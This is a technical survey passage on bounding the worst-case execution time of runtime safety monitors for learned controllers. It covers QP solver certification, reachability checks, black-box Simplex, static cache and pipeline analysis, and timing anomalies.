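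Cimini and Bemporad (2017), in *Exact complexity certification of active-set methods for quadratic programming*, showed how to compute the exact maximum number of iterations and arithmetic operations for one such solver. Their method covers families of problems in which the state affects only the linear part of the objective and the right-hand sides of the constraints. Arnström and colleagues used a later version of this analysis to get from iterations to time, in four steps:

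1. The analysis divides all possible states into regions. Every state in a region makes the solver go through the same sequence of working sets.
2. The team writes the solver so that the working set alone determines which instructions it executes and which memory addresses it reads. Two states in the same region then take exactly the same time, provided the processor starts in the same condition.
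3. They pick one state $\theta_i$ from each of the $N$ regions and time the solver on it, starting from a fixed processor condition $q_0$.
4. The longest of these times is the WCET:

$$\text{WCET} = \max_{i = 1, \dots, N} \tau(\theta_i, q_0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the measured time. Arnström and colleagues call the set of regions an *execution-time equivalent cover*, and it reduces infinitely many possible inputs to a finite list of tests.

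A normal search for the smallest number in a list stores a new value only when it finds a smaller one, so its running time depends on the order of the numbers. For the second step, the team uses a version that performs the same multiplications and additions for every entry, whether or not the entry is smaller than the current minimum.

They tested the method on a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, planning ten steps ahead. Each problem has 10 variables, 20 constraints and 8 parameters. The analysis found 89,149 regions in 14 seconds, and the microcontroller ran one problem from each in 627 seconds. The slowest took 136,809 clock cycles, or about 1.6 milliseconds at 84 MHz. They also ran a million random problems, and each took exactly the number of cycles predicted for its region. A commercial tool that analyses the compiled code gave a bound about 40 times higher.

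The number of tests grows much faster than the execution time. Planning 6 steps ahead gives 2,003 regions and a worst case of 48,543 cycles. Planning 14 steps ahead gives about 770 times as many regions (over 1.5 million), but the worst case is less than seven times as long (322,566 cycles). A region's test can be skipped if its sequence is only the beginning of another region's, because the longer sequence must take more time. This removes about a third of the tests at 14 steps, but the rest still take two and a half hours.

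The result is exact only if nothing interrupts the solver and the processor always starts in the tested state. The team ensured the same starting state by clearing the chip's instruction cache before each run. Both conditions would be much harder to meet on a processor with large caches and other tasks to run.

The method does not cover most safety filters for nonlinear machines. It assumes that the numbers that multiply the command in a barrier-function filter, $\nabla h_i(x)\,g(x)$, stay fixed, as they do for a linear machine that has to remain in a region with flat sides. But these numbers usually change with the state. In the spacecraft example, the direction that leads to a collision depends on where the other spacecraft is.

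### The same analysis on a flying drone

*On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC* (Wikner, Arnström and Axehill, 2026) applies the method to the Crazyflie, a 29-gram drone. Its controller tracks 12 state variables, plans 15 steps ahead and must produce a new command every 2 milliseconds on a 168 MHz microcontroller.

The team first analysed a large box of possible states, which produced 1,179,415 test problems. The solver exceeded the 2-millisecond limit on some of them. The team then tested the same number of states drawn at random from the same box, and these tests did not find the worst case. Engineers relying on the random tests could therefore have approved a controller that was too slow for part of its intended range.

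Many states in the box combine positions, speeds and angles that are unlikely to occur in a real flight. The team recorded a flight, fitted a tighter, tilted box around the recorded states and extended it well beyond them on every side. The longest time within this new box was 1.375 milliseconds. When they let the controller use the motors more freely, the analysis showed violations of the limit. In a flight with an even more aggressive setting, the drone missed its deadlines and dropped below its intended height.

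Wikner and colleagues relaxed some of the method's formal conditions because the drone runs a real-time operating system, and they did not account for rounding errors. The figure of 1.375 milliseconds is therefore the maximum observed in well-chosen tests. It also applies only to states similar to those of the recorded flight. This is a serious restriction for a safety monitor, because a gust or a faulty command from the network could push the drone outside those states when the monitor is most needed.

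### A solver with a fixed number of iterations

Wu and colleagues avoid the dependence on the state altogether. Their solver, EIQP, belongs to the *interior-point* family, whose members approach the solution through the inside of the permitted region instead of moving from one set of limits to another. Let $n$ be the number of variables plus the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that each variable be at least zero. After scaling, the initial error is at most $n + 1$, and each iteration multiplies it by

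$$r = 1 - \frac{0.414213}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

The number of iterations that brings the error down to a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ is therefore

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(n+1) - \ln \epsilon}{-\ln r} \right\rceil$$

This formula does not depend on the state, the objective or the constraint coefficients, so it covers the barrier-function filters that the active-set analysis leaves out. A filter the size of the spacecraft's has three commands, an upper limit on each and six barrier constraints, which gives $n = 12$. With a tolerance of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, EIQP always runs 135 iterations. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-8}$ raises this to 172, and a problem with $n = 100$ needs 438 iterations at $10^{-6}$.

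The drawback is that easy problems take as long as hard ones. Common interior-point solvers typically need fewer than 50 iterations, but they can fail to converge on some problems. Finishing early on easy problems brings little benefit for a monitor, because engineers must reserve processor time for the worst case anyway.

EIQP also detects when no command satisfies all the constraints, within the same number of iterations, which signals the monitor to call the fallback controller. Wu and colleagues tested it on random problems with contradictory constraints, 100 at each level of numerical difficulty. EIQP detected the contradiction in every problem, while two widely used solvers missed some. In a simulated cruise control, EIQP also detected when weaker brakes made the safety constraint impossible to meet.

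On an Apple M4 desktop processor, EIQP solved the cruise-control problem in an average of 0.065 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.008. MATLAB's two standard solvers averaged 0.297 and 0.361 milliseconds and varied far more. Wu and colleagues state that EIQP's execution time is certified to be below 0.075 milliseconds, but they obtained that limit by measurement, and it is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average. They prove only the number of iterations. The time per iteration still depends on the caches and on how the linear-equation routine reorders its rows, which varies with the numbers in the equations.

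The tolerance also affects safety. In a simulated F-16 with a control period of 50 milliseconds, EIQP took 8.7 milliseconds to plan 10 steps ahead and 47.6 milliseconds to plan 20. With plans of 15 or more steps, the aircraft slightly exceeded its limits because the problems were numerically difficult. A smaller tolerance removes these violations but adds iterations. In a safety filter, engineers could also tighten the constraints slightly so that a small error still leaves the machine safe.

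Each EIQP iteration solves a set of linear equations in time proportional to $n^3$, and the number of iterations grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the problem size $n$ multiplies the total work by about 11. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with $O(n^3)$ Time Complexity* (2025) presents a method that keeps a fixed number of iterations but reduces the growth in total work to $n^3$, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by about 8.

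### Predicting every state the machine can reach

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the machine might enter within a given time, allowing for errors in the sensors and the model. If that set does not touch an obstacle, no collision can happen in that time. The exact set is rarely computable, so practical methods compute a larger set that contains it.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, ran such a check on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The algorithm divides the prediction into ten time steps and encloses the car's possible states during each step in a box. If time remains, it starts again with steps half as long. This makes the boxes fit more tightly but doubles their number, so each pass takes about twice as long as the last. If the first pass takes 1 millisecond, four passes fit into 20 milliseconds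 and only five into 40.

This is an *anytime algorithm*, which has a usable answer early on and improves it for as long as it may run. For a monitor, an answer is usable only if it never understates the danger. Coarse boxes are acceptable because they can only make the car appear closer to an obstacle than it is. A half-finished check could miss a collision because the unexamined boxes may touch a wall, so the car's algorithm completes each pass and its collision check before using the result. If even the first pass does not finish in time, the only safe response is to call the fallback controller.

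A single finished pass that finds no overlap proves that the car is safe for the predicted time. Further passes help only when the coarse boxes touch an obstacle, by showing whether the danger is real. Too little computing time therefore causes needless takeovers, and on this car each one lasts at least 1.5 seconds, because the learned controller regains control only after issuing safe commands for 30 control periods in a row.

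Most quadratic-program solvers do not give a usable command if stopped early. The active-set solver that Arnström and colleagues tested finds a command that satisfies every constraint only in its last iteration, so a monitor that stops it before then must fall back.

The car's guarantee has two gaps. First, Musau and colleagues ran the algorithm on ordinary Linux, where it estimates whether another pass will fit, and they accepted that it would occasionally miss a deadline. A firm time limit would also require a maximum number of obstacles, since the algorithm compares its boxes with each one. Second, the check assumes that the car holds its present command for the whole prediction. It shows that this command causes no collision within that time, but not that the fallback controller could still prevent one if it took over at the end.

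Some checks also predict what the network will do next, which makes the monitor's work depend on the network's size. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, did this for a simulated wheeled robot whose network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, repeating the check every 0.2 seconds on a laptop. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of 10 made the robot react to obstacles sooner, but the predicted sets grew with every step. The fallback controller's share of the driving rose from 27% to 32%, and the trip took about 89 seconds instead of 78. Yang and colleagues accepted any setting whose average computing time was below 0.2 seconds, which still allows many individual checks to run late.

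### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

All the monitors so far must finish in time, or hand over to a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. The design of Mehmood and colleagues, called black-box Simplex, removes both requirements by always keeping a complete plan that it has already checked. In each control period it works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
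2. A second planner, also unverified, extends the command into a sequence that should end in permanent safety, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the machine or its sensors are uncertain, it uses reachability analysis instead.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the check runs out of time, the stored plan stays.
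5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan. It repeats the last command indefinitely if no new plan arrives.

Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the machine stays safe. The machine starts with a safe plan, the rest of a safe plan is still safe one step later, and only another safe plan can replace it. The proof does not depend on how good the two controllers are or how quickly the check runs. The xTRUCE system applied the same idea to a mobile network, using stored settings whenever its check was late.

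In one simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle at the same time. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, yet every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the minimum of 1.7. In another, four F-16s flew towards the same point. The original collision-avoidance networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while black-box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, just above the required 1,500, and so disturbed their intended routes much less. With three aircraft, the original networks let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while black-box Simplex kept them more than 1,600 feet apart.

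A late check cannot make the machine unsafe, but frequent late checks keep interrupting its task, because each one makes it switch to the stored plan. For seven robots with uncertain positions or movements, the reachability check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, out of a 300-millisecond control period. Checking the aircraft takes more computation. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor simulating fifteen in turn would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in each 2-second control period. Any plan that needed more flight time than that to reach permanent safety would time out.

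Uncertainty causes needless takeovers too. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not correct for errors, so the set of possible states can grow with every step until it touches an obstacle. The check must also allow for everything that could happen later. If the monitor approves a plan to stop at the roadside and a pedestrian then steps into the space, the plan is no longer safe unless the prediction included that possibility.

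Only the timer and the few instructions that fetch the next stored command still need a WCET bound. Engineers also have to make sure that a timeout cannot leave the stored plan half overwritten. The monitor can write each new plan to a separate area of memory and switch to it in a single instruction once the plan has passed the check.

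## Bounding execution time by static analysis of caches and pipelines

To turn a limit on the number of steps into a time limit, engineers need to know how long each step can take on the processor that will run the monitor. *Static analysis* calculates this from the compiled program and a model of the processor, without running the program. It covers all inputs and all permitted starting states of the hardware, so it gives a WCET bound instead of an observed maximum.

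Wilhelm and colleagues' survey describes the standard method, which has six steps. A tool reconstructs the possible paths through the compiled code, bounds the number of iterations of every loop, finds the values and memory addresses that can occur, predicts which memory accesses will hit the cache, calculates how long each stretch of code can take in the pipeline, and finds the slowest path.

Consider a monitor that checks eight constraints on the machine's state `x`:

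```c
for (i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
    margin = b[i] - dot(a[i], x);
    if (margin < warn[i]) {
        low[count] = i;        /* slower branch */
        count++;
    }
}
```

When a margin is small, the monitor takes a slower branch that records which constraint is at risk. A check on this branch takes 65 cycles if its code is already in the cache, and a check on the faster branch takes 40. Entering and leaving the loop takes 50 cycles in all, including any cache misses there.

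The loop's code fills three *cache lines*, the fixed-size blocks that a cache loads from memory. Every check uses lines 1 and 2, and the slower branch also uses line 3. Each miss adds 30 cycles. The constraint data are in on-chip memory with a fixed access time, so only instruction fetches can miss the cache.

### Rebuilding the paths from the compiled code

Most tools start from the executable, because cache behaviour depends on the addresses of instructions and variables, and only the executable shows them all. The tool decodes the instructions and groups them into *basic blocks*, which the processor always enters at the first instruction and leaves at the last. It then builds a *control-flow graph*, with an arrow wherever control can pass from one block to another. In the example, an entry block leads to the block that computes the margin. From there, one path goes straight to the end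 of the check and another goes through the slower branch first. The end of the check leads either back to the next constraint or out of the loop.

The graph may contain paths that the program can never take, since these can only raise the bound, but omitting a real path could make the bound too low. For example, if a monitor calls its fallback controller through a function pointer, the call instruction does not show which function it calls. A graph without that call would leave the fallback controller's time out of the bound. The commercial tool aiT finds many such call targets automatically, and engineers have to supply the rest.

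The bound must also cover code that the programmer did not write. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) presents an open-source tool for two inexpensive microcontrollers. One of them, the ESP32-C6, has no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so each of the 20 multiplications in the pendulum monitor's $x^T P x$ would become a call to a library routine, which the tool must also analyse. LLTA takes the graph from the compiler and compares it with the executable, instruction by instruction. If the executable calls a different version of a routine from the one in the graph, LLTA marks the bound as unsound.

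### Loop bounds, values and addresses

The calculated execution time is bounded only if every loop has a bound on its iterations. In the example, the counter `i` starts at 0, rises by 1 and stops at 8, so a tool can find the bound of eight iterations automatically. Bound-T, another tool in the survey, looks for a variable that changes by a bounded, non-zero amount in each iteration. If it can also bound the variable's first and last values, it can bound the number of iterations by dividing the difference between those values by the change per iteration.

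Such limits can be too high for nested loops. The pendulum's matrix $P$ is symmetric, so a programmer could compute $x^T P x$ from its 10 distinct entries, with an inner loop that runs for four iterations, then three, two and one. A tool that multiplies the largest iteration counts of the two loops would allow for 16 inner iterations. Engineers can correct this by specifying that the inner loop runs for at most 10 iterations in total.

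A solver with a fixed number of iterations, such as EIQP, poses no difficulty here. For an active-set solver, a general tool cannot work out the iteration limit from the code, so engineers must supply it from the mathematical analysis, usually as a note in the source code. If they enter 20 and the solver can run 25 iterations, the execution-time bound is wrong and the tool gives no warning. The monitor should therefore also stop the solver at the stated limit and fall back.

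*Value analysis* calculates the range of values each register and variable can have at each point in the program. This helps to bound the number of loop iterations and rule out impossible paths, and it also gives the addresses the program can read. If each row of `a` takes 16 bytes and the first starts at address 4096, then `i` between 0 and 7 means that every access lies between 4096 and 4223. If these data were in cached memory, the tool could narrow a check's read to one of eight rows but might not be able to identify which. In that case it could not prove a hit, and it would have to assume that the access might push out a line from any part of the cache the eight rows can occupy.

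### What the cache must and may contain

A cache is divided into *sets*, and each line of memory can go into only one of them. In a two-way cache, each set holds two lines. When a third arrives, a *replacement policy* determines which line to remove. The *least-recently-used* (LRU) policy removes the line that has gone unused the longest.

A line's *age* is the number of different lines in its cache set that the program has used since it last used that line, counting the line itself. In a $k$-way cache with LRU replacement, an access hits exactly when the line's age is at most $k$.

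A program can reach the same point by many paths, each with different cache contents. Listing them all would take too long, so the tool keeps two summaries. *Must analysis* records the greatest age each line can have. If that age is at most $k$, the line is in the cache on every path and the next access to it always hits. *May analysis* records the smallest age each line can have. If that age exceeds $k$, the line is not in the cache on any path and the next access to it always misses.

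Let $A(y)$ be the greatest possible age of line $y$, with $k+1$ standing for any line that might not be in the cache. When the program uses line $z$, must analysis updates the ages as follows:

$$A'(z) = 1, \qquad A'(y) = \begin{cases} A(y) + 1 & \text{if } A(y) < A(z) \\ A(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{for } y \ne z$$

Suppose a program has just used line $b$ and then line $a$, which fill a two-way set. It now reaches a branch. One side uses a new line $c$ from the same set, and the other uses nothing from this set. The numbers in brackets are ages:

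| Point in the program | Certainly in the cache | Possibly in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Before the branch | $a$ (1), $b$ (2) | $a$ (1), $b$ (2) |
| After the side that uses $c$ | $c$ (1), $a$ (2) | $c$ (1), $a$ (2) |
| After the other side | $a$ (1), $b$ (2) | $a$ (1), $b$ (2) |
| Where the two sides meet | $a$ (2) | $a$ (1), $c$ (1), $b$ (2) |

Using $c$ makes $a$ one step older and pushes $b$ out. Where the paths meet, must analysis keeps only the lines that appear on both paths, with the greater age, while may analysis keeps the lines that appear on either path, with the smaller age. An access to $a$ now certainly hits, and an access to some fourth line $d$ certainly misses. An access to $b$ could hit or miss, so a simple tool counts it as a miss. *Model Checking of Cache for WCET Analysis Refinement* (Touzeau, Maïza and Monniaux, 2017) refines such results with a model checker, a program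 that searches all reachable states.

In the constraint monitor, must analysis cannot at first prove any cache hits, because the loop's first block can be reached from the entry, where lines 1 and 2 are not guaranteed to be in the cache. Tools therefore analyse the first iteration of a loop separately from the others. Lines 1 and 2 then count as certain hits from the second check onwards. Line 3 does not, because all the earlier checks may have taken the faster branch. The analysis has to allow for two misses in total on lines 1 and 2, and eight on line 3.

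### Lines that miss at most once

Line 3 cannot miss eight times, because the first slow check loads it and nothing in the loop evicts it. *Persistence analysis* looks for lines like this, which can miss at most once each time the program enters the loop.

*Cache Persistence Analysis* (Stock, Hahn and Reineke, 2019) gives the simplest case, a loop that uses either line $x$ or line $y$ in each iteration. Must analysis cannot guarantee a hit on either line, because the program may not have used that line yet. But a two-way set can hold both, so each line can miss only on its first use. In general, a line is persistent if, once the program has used it, its age is at most $k$ whenever the program might use it again.

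An exact check would have to track every group of lines that the program can use in between, so most tools approximate. One method keeps only the size of the largest possible group, but it can count the same line again in each iteration of a loop and so find no limit. Another collects all the lines that could come in between, but it can combine lines from alternative paths. If a program uses $v$ and then either $w$ or $x$, the method collects all three, which is too many for a two-way set, although no single path uses more than two.

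Stock and colleagues built a method that finds every persistent line in the control-flow graph. They proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly, but on a standard set of test programs theirs took at most 23 times as long as the fastest approximation. Adding persistence analysis to must and may analysis lowered the WCET bounds by 17% on average, and by 52% when the tool did not treat the first iteration of each loop separately. With the tool's normal settings, the exact method improved on the best approximations by at most 2.4%, so engineers lose little precision by using one of those instead.

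### Why other replacement policies are harder

LRU suits analysis because the most recent accesses to a cache set determine its contents, whatever was there before. For example, after a program uses $a$ and then $b$ in a two-way LRU set, both are in the cache.

*First-in, first-out* (FIFO) replacement removes the line that arrived earliest, even if the program has just used it. Suppose the set already holds $a$, which arrived first, and $x$. The access to $a$ hits and changes nothing. The access to $b$ then misses and removes $a$. If $a$ had been missing at the start, the program would have loaded it, and it would still be in the set after the access to $b$. Which line $b$ removes therefore depends on whether the access to $a$ hit, and the tool often cannot determine that.

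Many real chips do not use true LRU, because simpler policies need less circuitry. Hölscher and colleagues found by measurement that the ESP32-C6 uses FIFO. The other chip that LLTA supports, the MSP430FR5994, appears to use LRU, but its maker does not document this, so LLTA treats the policy as unknown by default. Wilhelm and colleagues report that aiT's cache analysis needed changes for the PowerPC 755, which only approximates LRU, making its cache contents harder to predict. Random replacement is even harder to predict, and *Timed Games for Computing Worst-Case Execution-Times* (2010) treats it, for the worst case, as equivalent to a cache that always misses.

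### Timing each block

The tool next finds the longest time each basic block can take. On a very simple processor, it can add up fixed instruction times. The MSP430FR5994, for example, finishes each instruction before starting the next, and every combination that Hölscher and colleagues tested took exactly the number of cycles given in the manual.

The ESP32-C6 overlaps instructions slightly, so a division, for example, can finish a cycle earlier when certain instructions follow it. LLTA ignores such savings and uses the longest time measured for each kind of operation: 1 cycle for an addition, 10 for a division and 347 for a cache miss. The chip always predicts that a backward branch will jump and that a forward branch will not. The time a branch takes therefore depends only on its direction and on whether it jumps, so LLTA does not need to track earlier predictions.

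For a processor with more overlap between instructions, the tool simulates the pipeline itself. It starts each block with the set of all possible pipeline states at that point and advances them cycle by cycle. When the next state depends on something unknown, such as whether a memory access hits the cache, the simulation follows each possibility. The states at the end of one block become the starting states of the next.

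The same block often takes different amounts of time in different situations. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of a loop with 100 iterations in which one takes the full time and the others take half. If a tool used the full time for every iteration, the bound would be almost twice the true value. Tools therefore keep separate results for the first iteration of a loop and for calls to the same function from different places.

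### Finding the slowest path

The monitor has eight checks with two branches each, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible paths. Twenty checks would give more than a million. In *Efficient Microarchitecture Modeling and Path Analysis for Real-Time Software*, Li, Malik and Wolfe avoid listing paths by working out how often each block can run, a method called *implicit path enumeration*. They do this with an *integer linear program*, which maximises a sum under linear limits over whole-number unknowns.

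For the constraint monitor, let $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ count how often the program enters and leaves the loop, $x_{\text{fast}}$ and $x_{\text{slow}}$ the checks on each branch, and $x_{\text{back}}$ the jumps back for another check. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ count the misses on the three lines. The tool then has to

$$\text{maximise} \quad 50\,x_{\text{in}} + 40\,x_{\text{fast}} + 65\,x_{\text{slow}} + 30\,(m_1 + m_2 + m_3)$$

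subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{\text{in}} &= 1 \\
x_{\text{in}} + x_{\text{back}} &= x_{\text{fast}} + x_{\text{slow}} = x_{\text{back}} + x_{\text{out}} \\
x_{\text{fast}} + x_{\text{slow}} &\le 8\,x_{\text{in}} \\
m_1,\, m_2 &\le x_{\text{fast}} + x_{\text{slow}}, \qquad m_3 \le x_{\text{slow}}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line states that control leaves each part of the graph as often as it enters. The third is the loop bound, and the fourth allows each line at most one miss per use. The solver sends all eight checks down the slower branch and makes every access miss:

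$$50 + 8 \times 65 + 8 \times 3 \times 30 = 1{,}290 \text{ cycles}$$

Persistence adds one more condition, $m_1, m_2, m_3 \le x_{\text{in}}$. The checks themselves take as long as before, but only three misses remain:

$$50 + 8 \times 65 + 3 \times 30 = 660 \text{ cycles}$$

Engineers can add what they know about the machine. Suppose the eight constraints are an upper and a lower limit on each of four quantities. If the two warning zones for each quantity do not overlap, the quantity cannot be close to both limits at once, so at most four checks take the slower branch ($x_{\text{slow}} \le 4$) and the rest take the faster one.

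| What the analysis includes | Possible misses | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the cache | 24 | 1,290 cycles |
| Must analysis, with the first round separate | 10 | 870 cycles |
| Persistence | 3 | 660 cycles |
| Persistence, and at most four slow checks | 3 | 560 cycles |

At the ESP32-C6's 160 MHz, 660 cycles take about 4 microseconds. The benefit of persistence grows with the miss penalty. With that chip's 347 cycles per miss instead of 30, the first bound would be 8,898 cycles and the third 1,611.

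The solver has to find the true maximum, because any lower answer could be shorter than a real run. This can take very long in principle, but in practice the equations resemble those for flow through a network, which solvers handle well. The largest problem that Li and colleagues reported, an encryption program, had about 1,500 unknowns and needed two solver runs of about three minutes each on a 1990s workstation.

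Counts don't record order, which can make the bound too pessimistic. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a line from an outer loop and a line from an inner loop compete for the same place in the cache, and the program enters the inner loop only once. In the solver's solution, the program alternated between the two lines and missed every time. But the inner loop actually runs its ten rounds without interruption, so its line hits in at least nine of them. Limiting how often control can enter the inner loop ruled out this impossible solution.

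### When a faster step makes the program slower

The linear program adds 30 cycles for a miss and assumes that a hit would never have led to a longer run. This assumption is false on many processors. A *timing anomaly* occurs when a delay in one step shortens the whole run or, in some definitions, when it lengthens the run by more than the delay itself.

Li, Roychoudhury and Mitra, in *Modeling Out-of-Order Processors for Software Timing Analysis*, show how this happens in a processor that can run instructions out of order and has one multiplier and one unit for simple arithmetic. Instruction A is a multiplication that takes 3 or 4 cycles, depending on its inputs. B needs A's result, and C needs B's result. D is independent of these three, and E is a 4-cycle multiplication that needs D's result. If several instructions are ready for the same unit, the processor runs the one that comes first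 in the program.

| Instruction | Unit | Cycles used if A takes 3 | Cycles used if A takes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | multiplier | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| B | simple arithmetic | 3 | 4 |
| C | simple arithmetic | 4 | 5 |
| D | simple arithmetic | 5 | 3 |
| E | multiplier | 6–9 | 4–7 |
| Total | | 10 cycles | 8 cycles |

D becomes ready in cycle 3. If A has already finished, B is also ready and runs first, followed by C, so D waits until cycle 5. If A needs one more cycle, D runs immediately and E can start two cycles sooner. A tool that assumed the longest time for A would calculate 8 cycles, although the program can take 10.

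*A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies* (Reineke, Wachter and colleagues) calls this a scheduling anomaly and describes two other kinds. One comes from speculation, when the processor starts early on a predicted branch. If the first fetch from a wrongly predicted branch hits the cache, the processor may keep fetching and replace useful cache lines. A miss can delay it until the correct direction is known, which saves time overall. The third kind comes from the cache itself, when a hit and a miss leave different contents and those left by the miss suit the later code better.

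Because of anomalies, the tool cannot safely treat an unknown access as a miss, and engineers cannot assume that starting with an empty cache gives the slowest run. Following every possibility is safe but takes a lot of computation, since ten instructions with four possible times each give over a million combinations. Li, Roychoudhury and Mitra reduce the work by storing only the earliest and latest time at which each instruction can enter each pipeline stage. They start with very wide intervals and narrow them step by step. The resulting bound is safe but may be higher than a full search would give.

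### Processors that avoid anomalies

Processors that execute instructions in order can still have anomalies. Reineke and colleagues cite a study that found anomalies caused by the cache replacement policy of the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which has a simple in-order pipeline. FIFO and approximate LRU caches can also produce anomalies, but true LRU caches do not. *Computing Execution Times with eXecution Decision Diagrams* (2022) therefore holds that a safe and precise analysis must track a processor's internal states unless someone has shown that the processor has no anomalies.

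Some researchers have designed processors to make that proof possible. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) cites SIC, a pipelined core with provably predictable timing, and MINOTAuR, which is predictable despite using speculative execution. It also cites a 2024 study that used the proof assistant Coq to check that delays in a pipeline never speed up later work.

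An engineer who can choose the chip also has simpler options. *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018) describes an ideal processor for analysis, in which each instruction takes the same time regardless of its inputs and what the processor did before. Software chooses the cache contents in advance or loads them at known points. Keeping the monitor's three lines permanently in such a cache would lower its bound from 660 to 570 cycles and prevent other programs from raising it by replacing those lines.

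*CVA6-RT* (Zelioli, Reinwardt and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing open-source processor so that software can turn part of the cache into directly controlled memory while the system runs. The processor also responds to an interrupt in 12 cycles, a tenth of the original design's time, which helps when a timer has to call the fallback controller.

### What the bound takes for granted

WCET analysis proves a bound for a model of the processor, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to build and check such a model. Hölscher and colleagues took their instruction times and cache behaviour from measurements and do not claim that the result is correct. If the model gives 300 cycles for a miss that can take 347, every bound that relies on that figure may be too low, and LLTA cannot detect the error.

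The bound also holds for only one executable. A new compiler version or a larger library can move the monitor's code to other addresses. If its three lines all landed in the same set of a two-way LRU cache, each slow check would use them in turn, and loading each line would evict the one needed next. All 24 accesses could then miss, and the bound would return from 660 to 1,290 cycles, although the source code had not changed. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis for every new version of the executable, even when they change only the learned controller and link it into the same file.

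Execution time also depends on the hardware's starting state. The worked example assumes nothing about the cache's initial contents, so it allows for another program having just used the processor. But it assumes that nothing interrupts the monitor. If another task runs halfway through and replaces all three lines, the monitor may have to load them again, which adds 90 cycles. On a chip whose cores share a cache, programs on other cores can replace these lines at any moment. *Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis* (2026) limits the effect by calculating when each program can access the shared cache.

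### How tight the bounds are, and which tools produce them

Researchers usually judge a bound by comparing it with the longest run they can measure. Li, Malik and Wolfe studied each test program by hand to find its slowest input, then ran the program with that input on an Intel i960KB. Hölscher and colleagues ran each program five times with a single input.

| Program and processor | Longest measured run | Bound | Ratio |
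|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort, i960KB | 1,710 cycles | 1,740 cycles | 1.02 |
| Bubble sort, i960KB | 9.99 million cycles | 27.8 million cycles | 2.8 |
| Image transform, ESP32-C6 | 2,288 cycles | 2,590 cycles | 1.13 |
| Matrix multiplication, ESP32-C6 | 99,815 cycles | 143,211 cycles | 1.43 |
| Quicksort, ESP32-C6 | 3,232 cycles | 1,185,475 cycles | 367 |

The image transform and the matrix multiplication do nearly the same work for every input, as does a monitor that evaluates a fixed formula. Quicksort's running time depends heavily on the order of the data. Its ratio therefore reflects both pessimism in the analysis and the chance that the one tested input was easy, and the measurements cannot separate the two.

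Small details of the processor can matter as much as the algorithm. For a program that adds up two matrices, Li, Malik and Wolfe's bound was 2.5 times the measured time, largely because their model added about 50 cycles for each function call and each return. When they copied the called functions into the loop, the ratio fell to 1.13. Programmers of a monitor can also replace function calls in loops with the functions' code.

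The available tools differ mainly in which processors they can model:

| Tool | Access | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| aiT | Commercial, closed source | Real chips, including complex ones such as the PowerPC 755 |
| OTAWA | Open source | Any that the user describes in a special language |
| Heptane | Open source | Simplified MIPS and ARM processors with adjustable caches |
| LLVMTA | Research tool that uses commercial solvers | Textbook pipelines, both in-order and out-of-order |
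| LLTA | Open source | ESP32-C6 and MSP430FR5994 |

OTAWA, Heptane and LLVMTA help researchers compare methods, but a bound for a generic pipeline does not apply to a particular chip. An engineer who needs evidence for a real monitor will usually have to use aiT or choose a chip simple enough for LLTA. Hölscher and colleagues offer LLTA for research and teaching and do not guarantee its results.

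Every bound that LLTA reported as sound was above the measured time. On the MSP430FR5994, LLTA marked eight bounds as unsound because the programs used library routines that it could not analyse. Five of the eight were too low, and one program ran almost 1,800 times longer than its bound.

### Analysing a new program on the device itself

Engineers normally run these tools on a workstation before they deliver a machine. But industrial controllers can stay in service for 25 years or more, and their operators may want to add software that the manufacturer has never seen. In *WASM-WCET*, Seidler, Michelis and colleagues (2026) let the controller itself calculate a bound for each new program and reject any that is too slow.

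The programs arrive as WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. An interpreter on the controller carries out each WebAssembly instruction using several of the processor's own instructions. The analysis must also account for the interpreter's own loops. A single conditional branch can involve 16 of them, including one that searches the program for the end of the current block.

The manufacturer does the hardest part in advance, using aiT to bound the time that the interpreter needs for each WebAssembly instruction. Some of the interpreter's loops have natural limits, since a 32-bit number has a limited number of digits. For others, the manufacturer restricts what programs may contain, such as the number of inputs to a function. The time needed for the search depends on the distance searched, so the manufacturer stores it as a formula. When a new program arrives, the controller reads the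 actual distance from the program and inserts it into the formula.

The interpreter stores the results of earlier searches in a small two-way FIFO software cache. The controller applies a form of persistence analysis to this cache. If at most two entries map to the same set during a loop, each needs a full search only once.

An integer linear program would need too much memory for such a controller, so it uses an older method, the *timing schema*. The schema adds the times of consecutive steps, takes the longer of two branches and multiplies the time of a loop's body by the number of rounds. For the constraint monitor, this gives $50 + 8 \times (65 + 90) = 1{,}290$ cycles. If only the first round can miss the cache, it gives $50 + (65 + 90) + 7 \times 65 = 660$ cycles, the same bound as the linear program gives. But the schema cannot use the fact that at most four checks can be slow, so it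 cannot reach 560.

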